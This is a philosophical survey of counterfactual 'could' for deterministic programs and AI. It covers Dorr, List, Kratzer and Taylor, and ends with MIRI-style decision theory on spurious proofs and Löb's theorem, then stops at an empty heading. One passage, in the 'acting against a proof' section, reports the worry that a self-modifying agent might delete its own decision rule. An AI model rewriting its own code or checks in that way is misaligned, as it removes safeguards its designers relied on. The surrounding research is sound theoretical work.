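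Causal decision theory normally relies on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which the world in 10 million BC would have been the same whichever hand signal Suzie gave. So her choice makes no difference to whether *P* is true. In both columns, raising her hand leaves her $9 better off than lowering it. According to the theory, she should therefore raise it, even though she knows that she will lose. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and take a dollar from her each time.

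Dorr keeps causal decision theory but drops the miracles. If Suzie lowered her hand, the past would have led to that, so *P* would be true. If she raised it, the past would have been slightly different and *P* would be false. Lowering her hand would therefore certainly gain her $1 and raising it would certainly lose her $1, so she lowers it. Dorr's own argument uses a related bet of Ahmed's, in which Alice has to affirm or deny a deterministic law that she is almost certain is true. On Lewis's account, causal decision theory implies that she should deny it, because the law would have been false if she had made the other choice.

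Many philosophers value causal decision theory for its advice in Newcomb's problem, and Dorr's account keeps that advice. In the problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents are already settled. On Dorr's account, only microscopic details of the past would have been different if you had chosen differently, so the opaque box would have held the same amount of money.

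The drawback is that Suzie has to treat the remote past as varying with her choice, although she doesn't affect it. Ahmed thinks that a theory on which everyone's actions affect the remote past is no longer about causation. Dorr agrees that actions don't affect the remote past, and says that a counterfactual can link two events without either causing the other. That reply seems coherent, but it weakens the connection with causation that gave the theory its name. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara also keeps the theory but thinks that its usual form neglects the context-sensitivity of counterfactuals, and points to other deterministic cases that raise problems for a version based on Dorr's account.

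In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) tries to avoid the choice. On his theory, if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would not have been different. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* calls this an interventionist theory and disputes that it succeeds. An engineer who intervenes in a program doesn't have to suppose that the program had a different past, whether or not Gallow's theory works for the universe.

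### Steps that merge states

In physics, determinism may hold in both directions of time. Van Inwagen defined it to mean that the state of the world at any moment, together with the laws, entails its state at every other moment, earlier or later. Dorr notes that our deterministic physical theories also allow processes to happen in reverse. If we reversed the velocity of every molecule in a box of gas, the gas would go back through its earlier arrangements.

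Programs usually can't run backward, because their steps turn different states into the same state. Let *x* be a whole number from 0 to 7, stored as three binary digits, and let each step replace *x* by *x* OR 1, which sets the last digit to 1 and leaves the others alone. Then 4 (100 in binary) becomes 5 (101), and 5 stays 5. Someone who sees a 5 after the step can't tell from the 5 alone whether *x* was 4 or 5 before.

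Suppose the program starts with 6, so that *x* is 7 after the first step and every later one. Would *x* have been 5 after the second step if it had been 4 after the first? If we look for another past, we need a starting value from which the first step produces 4. There isn't one, because the step always produces an odd number. If we intervene instead, we let the first step finish, pause the program, write 4 into *x* and let it continue. The second step turns the 4 into a 5, so the answer is yes.

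It would be different if each step replaced *x* by *x* XOR 1, which flips the last binary digit. The step turns 5 into 4 and 4 into 5, and every number comes from exactly one other. To get a 4 after the first step, we can start with 5.

An extra line in the OR program could print a warning if *x* is even after a step. With that line added and nothing else altered, the program never prints the warning from any start. An engineer who writes 4 into *x* will see the warning, which shows that the line works, but not that the program could have printed it on the small-change or changed-history reading with its text intact. The same is true of the chess program that never castles.

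Sometimes, though, an intervention represents something that could really happen. If radiation flips a bit in the memory chip just after the first step, *x* may become 6 instead of 7, and the warning appears. This breaks the program's rule but no law of physics, so some physical past may well lead to it. Similarly, if the physics of the chip is reversible, the complete physical state after the step still determines whether *x* was 4 or 5 before it. That information is now in the rest of the chip and its surroundings, where the program can't read it.

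Dorr could be confident that almost any everyday event could have followed from a past very like the actual one, because brains and roulette wheels are sensitive to tiny differences. This isn't guaranteed for a program's outputs, because the program's text may exclude an output completely. The only ways to get that output are then to intervene or to change the text.

### The same compiler with other rules

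If LLVM's developers had never written their rule about powers of two, the compiler would have output a multiply instruction for multiplication by 8. But it is unclear whether a compiler without that rule would be the same compiler.

The strictest standard is that any change to the text makes a different program. The changed-history reading then never helps, because a program with this text gives a shift from this start, and a program with any other text is a different program. We might instead count two programs as the same if they behave the same way, so that renaming a variable makes no difference. But a program that gives a multiply from this start behaves differently, so it is still a different program, and all changed-history claims about different outputs from the same start are still false.

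Identifying a program by its name or line of development, by contrast, is too permissive. Programmers treat LLVM as one project through thousands of changes, and they would still call it LLVM if someone deleted the rule. By this standard, the compiler could have written the sonnet, because its developers could, by small steps over many years, turn it into a program that prints one while keeping the name.

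Counting the edits doesn't solve the problem either. If a chess program picks the move with the highest score, reversing one comparison sign makes it pick the lowest, which turns a strong player into a terrible one. But a programmer can change every line by translating the program into another language, and it will still play the same moves.

It seems better to consider the program's job. A C compiler has to produce instructions that do what the source code requires, and a multiply instruction does this as correctly as a shift. LLVM without the rule would still be a compiler, with one fewer optimisation, while the sonnet printer would not be. This standard therefore matches what programmers would expect.

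However, it gives them too easily. Suppose a program's job is to play legal chess. For every legal move in a given position, someone could have written a program that plays it. So if the makers might have written anything that does the job, the program could have played any legal move, and we learn nothing about it that we couldn't learn from the rules of chess. We have to restrict the claim to program texts that the makers might realistically have written, which requires evidence about the makers. If LLVM's developers had argued about the rule and nearly left it out, saying that the compiler could easily have output a multiply would be informative, but mostly about the developers.

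Van Inwagen imagines that every dog, past, present and future, would die if exposed to a certain virus, and that breeders could have produced an immune kind of dog but never will. He uses this example to show that "dogs die if exposed to the virus" is not a law of nature, even though it is true of every dog. The example also shows that the breeders' power to produce immune dogs doesn't give any actual dog the power to survive the virus. Similarly, an existing compiler doesn't gain an ability just because developers could have written a different compiler.

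A programmer who needs a multiply instruction today isn't helped by knowing that the developers might have left out the rule, unless she can edit the compiler or persuade someone else to. But if she wants to know why the chess program lost, "it would have castled if its makers had scored castling properly" identifies the mistake and who made it. Similar claims about language models are about how their makers trained them.

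The makers of the chess program could move the castling score from the program's text into a settings file without changing any of the program's moves. The score would then be part of the starting condition, where a user could change it, so an output that previously needed a different past would need only a different setting. Whether a claim belongs to the changed-history reading therefore depends partly on where the makers draw the line between text and settings, and anyone making the claim should say where that line is.

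### Other actions, other code

A program might also reason about what it could have done itself. In 2020, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor considered a robot that learns its source code is *A*. The robot has a choice between actions X and Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates *A* with the observations it had at the time, and the simulation also gives X. Yet the robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y. If it imagines *A* giving Y from the same observations, it imagines a contradiction.

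Taylor's proposal, policy-dependent source code, lets the code vary with the action. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, perhaps *B*. It would then have read *B* instead of *A* when it looked up its code. The robot's mistake was to consider a different action while assuming it would still have read *A*.

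This makes the robot's earlier observations depend on what it does later. The change also extends to the robot's programmers, who would have had to write *B*, and to whatever led them to write it. Taylor thinks the explanation would eventually end in different initial conditions, random events or laws. Like Dorr, she avoids a contradiction by changing the past, but her changes include what the programmers typed, whereas his are too small for anyone to notice. Her changes are also less definite, because many different texts can produce the same policy and the proposal doesn't yet specify which one *B* would be.

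One objection is that such pasts may be too different from ours to guide decisions. Suppose a program has chosen many times between left, which always pays $10, and right, which pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to model a world where its code goes right despite this experience. The worlds in which someone writes such code may be unusual in other ways, and in some of them going right might pay $100. The program could then go right in the actual world, where it gets $5. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to maximise its winnings calculating, with its code unchanged, that it should take the smaller sum. If it goes right, we should conclude that it isn't purely a maximiser.

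That is a good reason to infer different code from a different action. If someone reports that a compiler turned a multiplication by 8 into a multiply instruction, for the usual processor with the usual settings, we should suspect that the compiler lacks the rule about powers of two. But this inference doesn't show that the $5 would still have been $5. An intervention works better here, because an engineer who sets the program's choice to "right" leaves the payoffs unchanged.

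The two approaches also disagree about copies. *Can you control the past?* describes two deterministic software twins that receive identical inputs, and argues that each can in a sense control what the other does, however far apart they are. If an engineer intervenes in one twin and changes its choice, the other still makes its original choice. But if the first twin had chosen differently because their shared code was different, the other would have too.

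## Possibilities that appear at a coarser level of description

Most readings of "could" suppose that something had been different, such as the seed, the program text or the past. The philosopher Christian List thinks that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise even without such a supposition. A description of people's beliefs, desires and surroundings leaves out the exact arrangement of their atoms, so it may be compatible with several actions. List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011, final version 2014) makes this precise with a construction that also works for programs.

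### Two seeds, one description

The construction starts with a set of detailed states, a set of coarse states, and a map, σ, that assigns one coarse state to each detailed state. The coarse state can't change unless the detailed state does, but several detailed states may share a coarse state, just as many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature.

A history is a sequence of states over time. In a deterministic system, two detailed histories that agree up to some moment also agree from then on. But if we apply σ to every state in two different detailed histories, the resulting coarse histories may agree for a while and then diverge. List calls an action "agentially possible" for someone at a given moment if some coarse history matches theirs up to that moment and then includes the action.

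Suppose that a chess program's detailed state consists of the position, the thinking time and the seed. We can measure thinking time by the number of positions the program may examine, so that the speed of the computer doesn't matter. The map leaves out the seed:

σ(position, thinking time, seed) = (position, thinking time)

In position *q*, with a limit of 1,000, the program gives castling and a knight move the same top score. It breaks the tie by castling if the seed is even and moving the knight if it is odd. With a limit of 50,000, it gives castling a higher score than the knight move.

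| Detailed state | Coarse state | Move |
|---|---|---|
| (*q*, 1,000, 6) | (*q*, 1,000) | Castles |
| (*q*, 1,000, 7) | (*q*, 1,000) | Moves the knight |
| (*q*, 50,000, 6) | (*q*, 50,000) | Castles |
| (*q*, 50,000, 7) | (*q*, 50,000) | Castles |

If the program had the lower limit and a seed of 7, it moved the knight but could have castled. With the higher limit, it could not have moved the knight. With either limit, it could not have pushed a rook's pawn, because that move scores lower and no seed leads to it. So some claims that the program could have made a different move are true and others are false, as a useful meaning of "could" requires. Unlike the small-change reading, this one needs no measure of distance, because all seeds count equally and changes to the position don't count.

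The result depends on the map, though. If the map leaves out nothing or everything, the result is one of the two trivial readings.

List's use of whole histories also has a strange consequence for programs. Suppose the program keeps one seed for the whole game, and the same even-or-odd rule already broke a tie on move 5. The move it played reveals whether the seed is even, so every coarse history with the same moves continues in the same way at the next tie, on move 12. The program could have done otherwise on move 5 but not on move 12. A better random number generator only postpones the problem, because each two-way tie rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 64 ties, only about one 64-bit seed would fit the game so far. List's later paper on AI avoids this by considering only the current coarse state, as the table does.

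### "Can" in view of what?

Ordinary uses of "can" also leave out some facts. In *What "Must" and "Can" Must and Can Mean* (1977), the linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed that "can" always has a qualifier, often unspoken, of the form "in view of X". As List explains her account, "A can do B in view of X" is true if A's doing B is logically consistent with the facts X picks out. For example, we can travel from London to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of our finances.

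David Lewis gave a similar example in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He can speak Finnish and an ape can't, in the sense that his larynx and nervous system would allow it and the ape's wouldn't. But in another sense Lewis can't speak Finnish, because he has never learned it. The two statements are consistent because each is relative to a different set of facts.

Kratzer applied her account to a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A Professor Schielrecht says the question makes no sense because, given the whole situation, including his dispositions, the murderer could only have done what he did. Kratzer replied that the professor had supplied the wrong qualifier. The judge was probably asking what the murderer could have done given certain aspects of the situation, and that question doesn't have a trivial answer.

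List considers his view broadly consistent with Kratzer's, but when he quotes this passage he replaces her "such and such aspects of the situation" with "our best agential description of the situation". This is a substantial change, because Kratzer lets the context of a conversation determine which facts are held fixed, and they can be facts of any kind. Someone could hold the chess program's seed fixed and leave out the position. For List, our best theory of agents determines what is held fixed, which is everything at the level of that theory but not the finer physical detail. Kratzer's claim is also about what a word means, whereas List thinks the possibilities at the agential level are real features of the world.

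Kratzer's account can give the answers programmers expect about the compiler. In view of what the line of C code means, the compiler could have produced a multiply instruction but not a sonnet. In view of the compiler's rules and the constant 8, it could have produced only a shift. But these answers depend on which facts we choose to hold fixed. If someone holds fixed only that a compiler writes a file, then it could have written the sonnet, and nothing in Kratzer's account makes that a bad choice. Two people can use the account to find out whether they really disagree, but not to decide which facts to hold fixed.

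List's account is stricter and gives a less welcome answer about the compiler. If we describe the compiler by its source code and settings, only one output is possible, so it could not have produced a multiply instruction for 8. If we describe it only as "translating a multiplication by a constant", it could produce a shift or a multiply, but not a sonnet. But that description is hard to defend as our best one, because it omits the 8, which explains why the compiler used a shift.

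Language models fit List's account better. Engineers often describe a model by its weights, prompt and temperature, and treat the choice of each token as random. This description leaves out the seed and the load on the server, so under it the model that wrote "Queens, New York" could have written "New York City". But if the sampler may pick any token, however low its score, every short text has some chance of appearing, including a sonnet in reply to a question about Feynman.

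Counting actual seeds leads to a different problem. With everything else fixed, a 64-bit seed allows at most 2⁶⁴ answers to a prompt, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁷⁵⁰ texts of 150 tokens. The seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of these texts, and arbitrary details of the random number generator determine which ones. A user learns more from a probability, such as "one answer in a hundred", than from "possible". List notes that we can assign probabilities to coarse histories on the basis of the detailed histories behind them.

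### Why describe people as agents?

List describes people as agents because we can't explain human behaviour without doing so, and he thinks our best guide to what exists in any domain is the best theory of that domain. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he points out that unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to conclude that unemployment isn't real. He also imagines one taxi driver who takes him to Victoria Station and another who takes him to King's Cross. It would be extremely hard to say in terms of physics what the two trips have in common, but it is easy once we say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

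Decision theory describes people as selecting from a set of options. Adding an option can change what the theory predicts even if nobody chooses it. List concludes that unchosen options must have been open to people in at least a thin sense. He regards this conclusion as provisional, and would no longer say that people can do otherwise if psychologists discovered that a person's psychological state allows only one action.

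Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, agrees that the study of behaviour needs alternative possibilities, but not that it needs the kind List proposes. List holds only the large-scale facts fixed, and Knowles objects that small-scale facts can matter too. Suppose a man has two shiny pieces of metal, and only one has the atomic structure of gold. This difference is relevant to which piece he can bend with his teeth. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, makes a similar objection with an "atomic slit case", in which physical detail affects what an agent can do.

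List also holds all the large-scale facts fixed, including what the person wants. Knowles thinks this gets the order wrong. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we first list the flavours on sale and then use his tastes to narrow the list. If we had already used his tastes to work out what he could buy, we would have nothing left to help us predict which of the remaining options he would choose. List can reply that several options may be possible when only one is rational. He takes Martin Luther's "I can do no other" to mean that Luther couldn't do otherwise without betraying his convictions. Knowles accepts that prediction can work this way, but points out that the prediction would be safer if only one option remained. He also doubts that deterministic laws of behaviour would be a disaster for psychology, since psychologists would presumably try to discover them.

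List's reply about Luther works because people sometimes act against their convictions. A chess program that always plays the highest-scoring move never does anything comparable. Once its description includes the scores, the program can do otherwise in List's sense only when moves tie for the highest score, and then the scores give no reason to choose one over another.

Knowles himself proposes holding the external facts fixed, including the microscopic ones, and leaving a gap where the person's desires, values and aims would be. If the person could act differently given the external facts alone, they have what he calls the "gap-agential" possibility of doing otherwise. He means this to avoid the problem that the example of Larry and the red candy raised for the conditional analysis. If a hypnotist has made someone unwilling to go for a walk, Knowles counts the hypnosis as an external obstacle,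 so she isn't free to go.

He supports the proposal by considering excuses. "Anyone in my circumstances would have done the same" is a good excuse if it means that even a saint would have done it. It is no excuse if the circumstances include the speaker's own character, because then it means only that anyone exactly like her would have done the same.

A chess program's closest equivalent to desires is the way it scores positions. If we leave the scoring unspecified, a program that always ranks castling last could have castled, because it would have with a different scoring. On List's account it could not have, because no random seed leads it to castle. Knowles's answer, that it could have, is useful for finding out whether the scoring or some outside obstacle prevented castling. It is less useful for predicting the program's play, since a programmer could write a scoring to favour any legal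 move.

Knowles's proposal is harder to apply to a language model. He counts abilities, such as how fast someone solves mathematical problems, among the external facts. But training stores a model's skills and anything resembling its preferences in the same weights, so it is hard to leave out the preferences while keeping the skills. Knowles admits that even for people he has no general account of which desires are really their own.

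### Does leaving out the seed just hide a cause?

The seed is still part of the computation when the description leaves it out. The program moved its knight because the seed was 7, and someone who says it could have castled may simply not have looked at the seed. Knowles insists that freedom can't depend on ignorance like this, and notes that *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock* (Elzein and Pernu, 2017) raised this difficulty for List.

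List replies that his critics are only repeating what he has already granted, that the detailed level is deterministic. The coarse level is indeterministic if one coarse state can be followed by different coarse states, and this definition doesn't mention detailed states. He adds that we should treat the possibilities in a coarse description as real if we can't explain the facts without that description, as we do in chemistry and biology. There may not be a most detailed level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could coherently alternate between determinism and indeterminism.

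This last point doesn't help with programs, which by definition have a most detailed level. The seed is also much easier to find than the relevant facts about a brain, since an engineer can print it. The seed explains why the program moved its knight instead of castling, but the coarse description leaves it out.

The coarse description better explains how the program usually plays. An engineer with a complete list of past seeds would still use the position and thinking time to explain when the program castles, because their relationship to castling also holds for seeds nobody has tried. So someone who knows everything about a run can still learn from "it could have castled" how the program plays across runs with the same position and thinking time. The statement doesn't imply that this run might have ended differently with the same seed.

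Several critics think List needs more than this. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the foundations of the problem of free will*, accept that his model is consistent but deny that it makes free will compatible with determinism. The actual detailed state determines the later detailed states, which determine the later coarse states. So although the coarse histories branch, only one branch can follow from the actual state. The program with seed 7 would need an even seed instead in order to castle.

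In *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025), Cyr and Gilley conclude that List hasn't avoided the consequence argument, van Inwagen's argument about the judge, because List has to let either part of the past or the laws of nature vary to get more than one possible action. Earlier defenders of free will did this openly, and Cyr and Gilley complain that List does it without saying so or explaining why it is acceptable. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (2024) also classifies his view as classical compatibilism, but considers this "not that bad".

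The critics seem right about the chess program. It can castle only if it starts from a different seed, so List's reading does rely on different starting conditions. But he adds a reason, which distance alone doesn't provide, to vary some parts of the starting condition and not others. The seed may vary while the position stays fixed, because the position helps to explain how the program plays in general and the seed doesn't.

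### Free will in AI systems

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a paper he revised in 2025, applies his account to AI. He says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It sometimes has several courses of action open to it.
3. Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant intention it would not have acted as it did, and with that intention it would act the same way in similar circumstances.

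List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as such an agent. A system that runs deterministic algorithms can still meet them, because the second condition concerns the coarse level. He doesn't require consciousness, and he thinks moral responsibility requires more than free will, including a capacity for moral thought.

List denies that a chess computer has free will, though McCarthy had said it does. List argues that we can describe the computer equally well as a function that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. This is convincing for the game with five counters, where the whole function fits in a short table. For chess, the table would be far too large to write out, and the obvious short description is that the program plays the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that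 if we need the program's objective to state the function, we may not have eliminated choice from the description.

List would describe a current AI system as having free will if it is so complex that we can't in practice explain it except as an agent that makes choices. He thinks there are good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents, and cites evidence that language models develop internal representations of space and time. But he also reports the objection that a model's inconsistent answers count against its having stable beliefs. A system that acts only when prompted could have free will while it works on a task and be inactive the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal.

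The problem with this standard is that what we can explain in practice depends on our tools. If researchers found a simple mechanical explanation of a system, the system might lose its free will without changing. In the abstract of the 2024 version, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent, while in the final version of August 2025, List asks only for "good explanatory reasons". The newer wording reduces the problem, since a good explanation can remain good after someone finds another. But it also makes the chess computer harder to exclude. List excludes it in the revised paper by requiring the explanation in terms of choice to be better than the alternatives.

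Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, reached a firmer conclusion in 2025. According to Neuroscience News, he used the theories of Dennett and List to study two generative AI agents and found that generative AI meets all three conditions. He also suggested that moral responsibility may shift from developers to AI agents. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that developers pass on their moral convictions to AI and so need to know enough moral philosophy.

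*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against this shift of responsibility. If a useful explanation is enough for free will, companies could avoid blame by pointing to their systems' agency. The paper distinguishes the ability to function autonomously from "robust" free will, which requires a system to be able to revise its ultimate ends in light of its values. It holds that robust free will presupposes consciousness and attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that no current AI system has it. If that is right, we have a reason not to hold a language model responsible for its answer about Feynman's birthplace, but the model could still have given the other answer in List's sense.

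## Reasoning about an output that the program does not give

An engineer who wants to know what a chess program would have played with another seed can change the seed and run the program again. The question is harder for a program that is still computing which action to take. To compare two actions, it has to work out what each would lead to, although it will take only one of them. If it can read its own source code and prove statements about programs, it may be able to prove which one it will take. Supposing that it takes the other action then contradicts something it has proved, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that we can't fully define a good decision without solving this problem, because the definition has to evaluate actions that a deterministic procedure doesn't take.

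### When the "if" part cannot be true

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part could not be true. Suppose a program *P* returns A when run from a starting condition *s*. This is a mathematical fact, since anyone who follows the program's instructions from *s* arrives at A. "If *P* had returned B from *s*, the user would have won" is therefore a counterpossible. "If *P* had started from *s*′, the user would have won" is an ordinary counterfactual, because *P* can start from *s*′.

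Ordinary logic makes every conditional with an impossible first half true. Its simplest "if", the material conditional, is false only when the first half is true and the second half is false. Since *P* doesn't return B, "if *P* returns B, then X" is true for every X, including "the Moon is made of cheese". We can also derive X from the assumption that *P* returns B, once we have proved that it doesn't. Under that assumption, "*P* returns B or X" is true, because its first half is. But we have proved that the first half is false, so X must be true. Logicians call the rule that a contradiction implies every statement the principle of explosion.

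The standard nearest-worlds analysis gives the same result, because a conditional cannot be false if its first half holds in no world. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the problem with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On the standard analysis, it is true both that we would have been surprised if he had succeeded and that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan.

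Some philosophers accept this result, partly because it keeps the logic simple and strong. But people seem to reason about impossible things, sometimes correctly. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This conditional statement seems informative, and would still seem so after someone had proved that P and NP are different.

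Huang and Wen want to make some counterpossibles false without giving up more logic than necessary. They divide impossible worlds into those where classical logic holds and those where it fails. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, so a world where it has atomic number 50 is impossible, but we can still use classical logic to reason about that world and conclude, for example, that gold would be a metal there. We can't rely on classical logic in a world where a statement and its negation are both true. In the stronger of their two systems, every "if" part picks out at least one world, so no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check.

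A program that returns something other than its actual output is hard to place in this scheme. "*P* returns B" is consistent on its own but contradicts the rules of arithmetic, which we need to work out what any program does. Their logic also leaves open which worlds to consider when evaluating an "if". Its rules allow one choice of worlds in which returning B earns $10 and another in which it earns nothing. So the logic allows some counterpossibles to be false, but a program that has to choose an action also needs a way to determine which ones are false.

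### Five dollars or ten

The difficulty can make a program get a very easy choice wrong. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, work through, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies the theory of AI. The example has two programs. The world program, *U*, runs the agent program, *A*, and returns 5 if *A* returns 5 and 10 if *A* returns 10. *A* has the text of both programs, including its own, which a program can reconstruct as it runs. It works as follows:

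1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if *A* returns 5, *U* returns *x*, and if *A* returns 10, *U* returns *y*", where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise, it returns 10.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express these statements because we can encode program texts as numbers.

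We would expect the agent to take the $10. But consider the statement *S*: "if *A* returns 5, *U* returns 5, and if *A* returns 10, *U* returns 0". Suppose that *S* has a proof and that *A* finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, *A* returns 5. *U* then returns 5 as well, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because *A* doesn't return 10 and a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true.

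This argument relies only on the texts of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove its conclusion, "if *S* is provable, then *S*". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind that proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*" also proves *S*. So *S* has a proof, and given enough time, *A* finds it and takes the $5.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Let *L* be the statement "if *L* is provable, then *S*". If *L* is provable, the system can prove both *L* and that *L* is provable, which together give a proof of *S*. We already know that if *S* is provable, then *S*. So if *L* is provable, then *S*. This is what *L* states, so we have proved *L*. That makes *L* provable, and *S* follows.

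The agent has made no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. A longer search wouldn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching for a long time. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, since its conclusion that taking the $10 leads to nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. An engineer can replace *A* with a program that always returns 10, run *U* and see that it pays $10.

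Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers an agent that searches for a proof of each action's payoff separately and takes the action with the highest payoff. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which these agents are meant to make precise.) For this agent, the argument must also assume that if "taking the $10 leads to $0" has a proof, the agent finds it before any proof that taking the $10 leads to some other amount. If the argument worked without any such assumption, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic would contradict itself. The danger therefore comes from what the agent can prove about the order of its own search.

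*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a helper program. Action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10. The helper looks only for a proof that action 1 pays $5 and that every other action pays at most $5. By Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, and takes the $5. A bad order can also arise by accident. If *U* carries out a long calculation before it pays the $10, a proof that it pays $10 has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it. A helper that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

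### Taking the highest payoff found

Two years earlier, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) had described an agent that avoids the mistake with the two bills. The agent goes through all proofs up to a fixed length, collects every proved statement of the form "if *A* returns *a*, *U* returns *u*", and returns the action with the highest *u*. It can quickly prove from the text of *U* alone that returning 5 leads to 5 and returning 10 leads to 10. So it takes the $10, unless it also finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more.

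Suppose the agent found a proof that taking the $5 leads to $1,000. It would take the $5 and receive $5, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof within the agent's limit, though there are longer ones. We can follow the agent's whole run and prove that it takes the $10. Taking the $5 contradicts this, so anything follows from it by explosion, including that the agent gets $1,000. The agent never reaches these proofs, so it can assign a payoff to each action without finding out that all but one are impossible.

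Slepnev called this "a workable concept of 'could'". It develops Yudkowsky's account of a planner that treats all its actions as available while it searches. Yudkowsky's planner had no access to its own text, whereas Slepnev's agent has the complete text of itself and its world. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that the world program takes no input, so its output is fixed, yet the agent can be said to control it.

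The method has several problems. The length limit is arbitrary, because nothing in *U* determines how long the search should be, and a low limit may exclude the honest proofs. Slepnev also described the procedure as completely impractical, since the number of proofs grows enormously with their length. It also works only for an agent's own actions, and he wrote that it would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another.

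A commenter identified a further limitation. Suppose the search shows that action 1 leads to $5 and action 2 leads to $1,000. The agent takes action 2, and the argument guarantees that it gets $1,000, but not that action 1 would have paid $5. The commenter thought the claim about action 1 has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a proof of it. On this view, Slepnev's "could" applies to the program while it is choosing, and can't be used afterwards to find out what the agent missed.

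### Acting against a proof

Searching without a length limit would remove the arbitrary number, but it would also bring back the spurious proofs. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) deals with them by using a rule from another researcher, Vladimir Nesov:

1. If there is a proof that the agent doesn't take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that provably follows from that action. If it can't find one for every action, it gives up.
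3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The rule in step 1 is known as "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the two-bill problem, the text of *U* lets us prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. Suppose there were also a proof that taking it leads to $0. *U* can't return both, so the two proofs together would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. By step 1, the agent would then take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10.

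Benson-Tilsen showed that something like this rule is unavoidable for a simple class of agents, which know the order in which they check possible payoffs for each action. If such an agent could prove that it won't take an action, every payoff would provably follow from that action, so it would record whichever payoff it checks first. By his theorem, an agent that checks $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill takes the $5. An agent that checks $10 first for both bills takes the $10, because if it could prove that it won't take the $10 bill, it would record $10, the best possible payoff, for that bill and then take it. Checking the best possible payoff first therefore has the same effect as playing chicken. He proved that no other order guarantees the best result in every case.

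The rule has considerable drawbacks. Step 1 requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer program can do. Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and that an agent able to rewrite its own text might delete the rule. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to agents that use probabilities. The chance of a good result given an action is the chance of both divided by the chance of the action. If the agent is certain not to take the action, this is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

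A programmer could avoid the division by zero by giving every action a tiny chance of happening, but then the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from the action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always makes a bad choice and makes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. When it considers the best action, it reasons that it must be damaged and would pay a lot of money to be reset, so it may rate the best action below the bad one.

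We could also try to block Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to self-referential statements combined with three common assumptions about knowledge or belief: an agent knows whatever follows from things it knows, it knows that it knows them, and it knows everything that is provable. The paper presents two weaker logics in which Löb's theorem doesn't arise. These may help with agents whose beliefs don't obey all three assumptions, but they don't help with Slepnev's agents, because the corresponding rules for provability are facts about arithmetic that a programmer can't change.

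### Evaluating someone else's program

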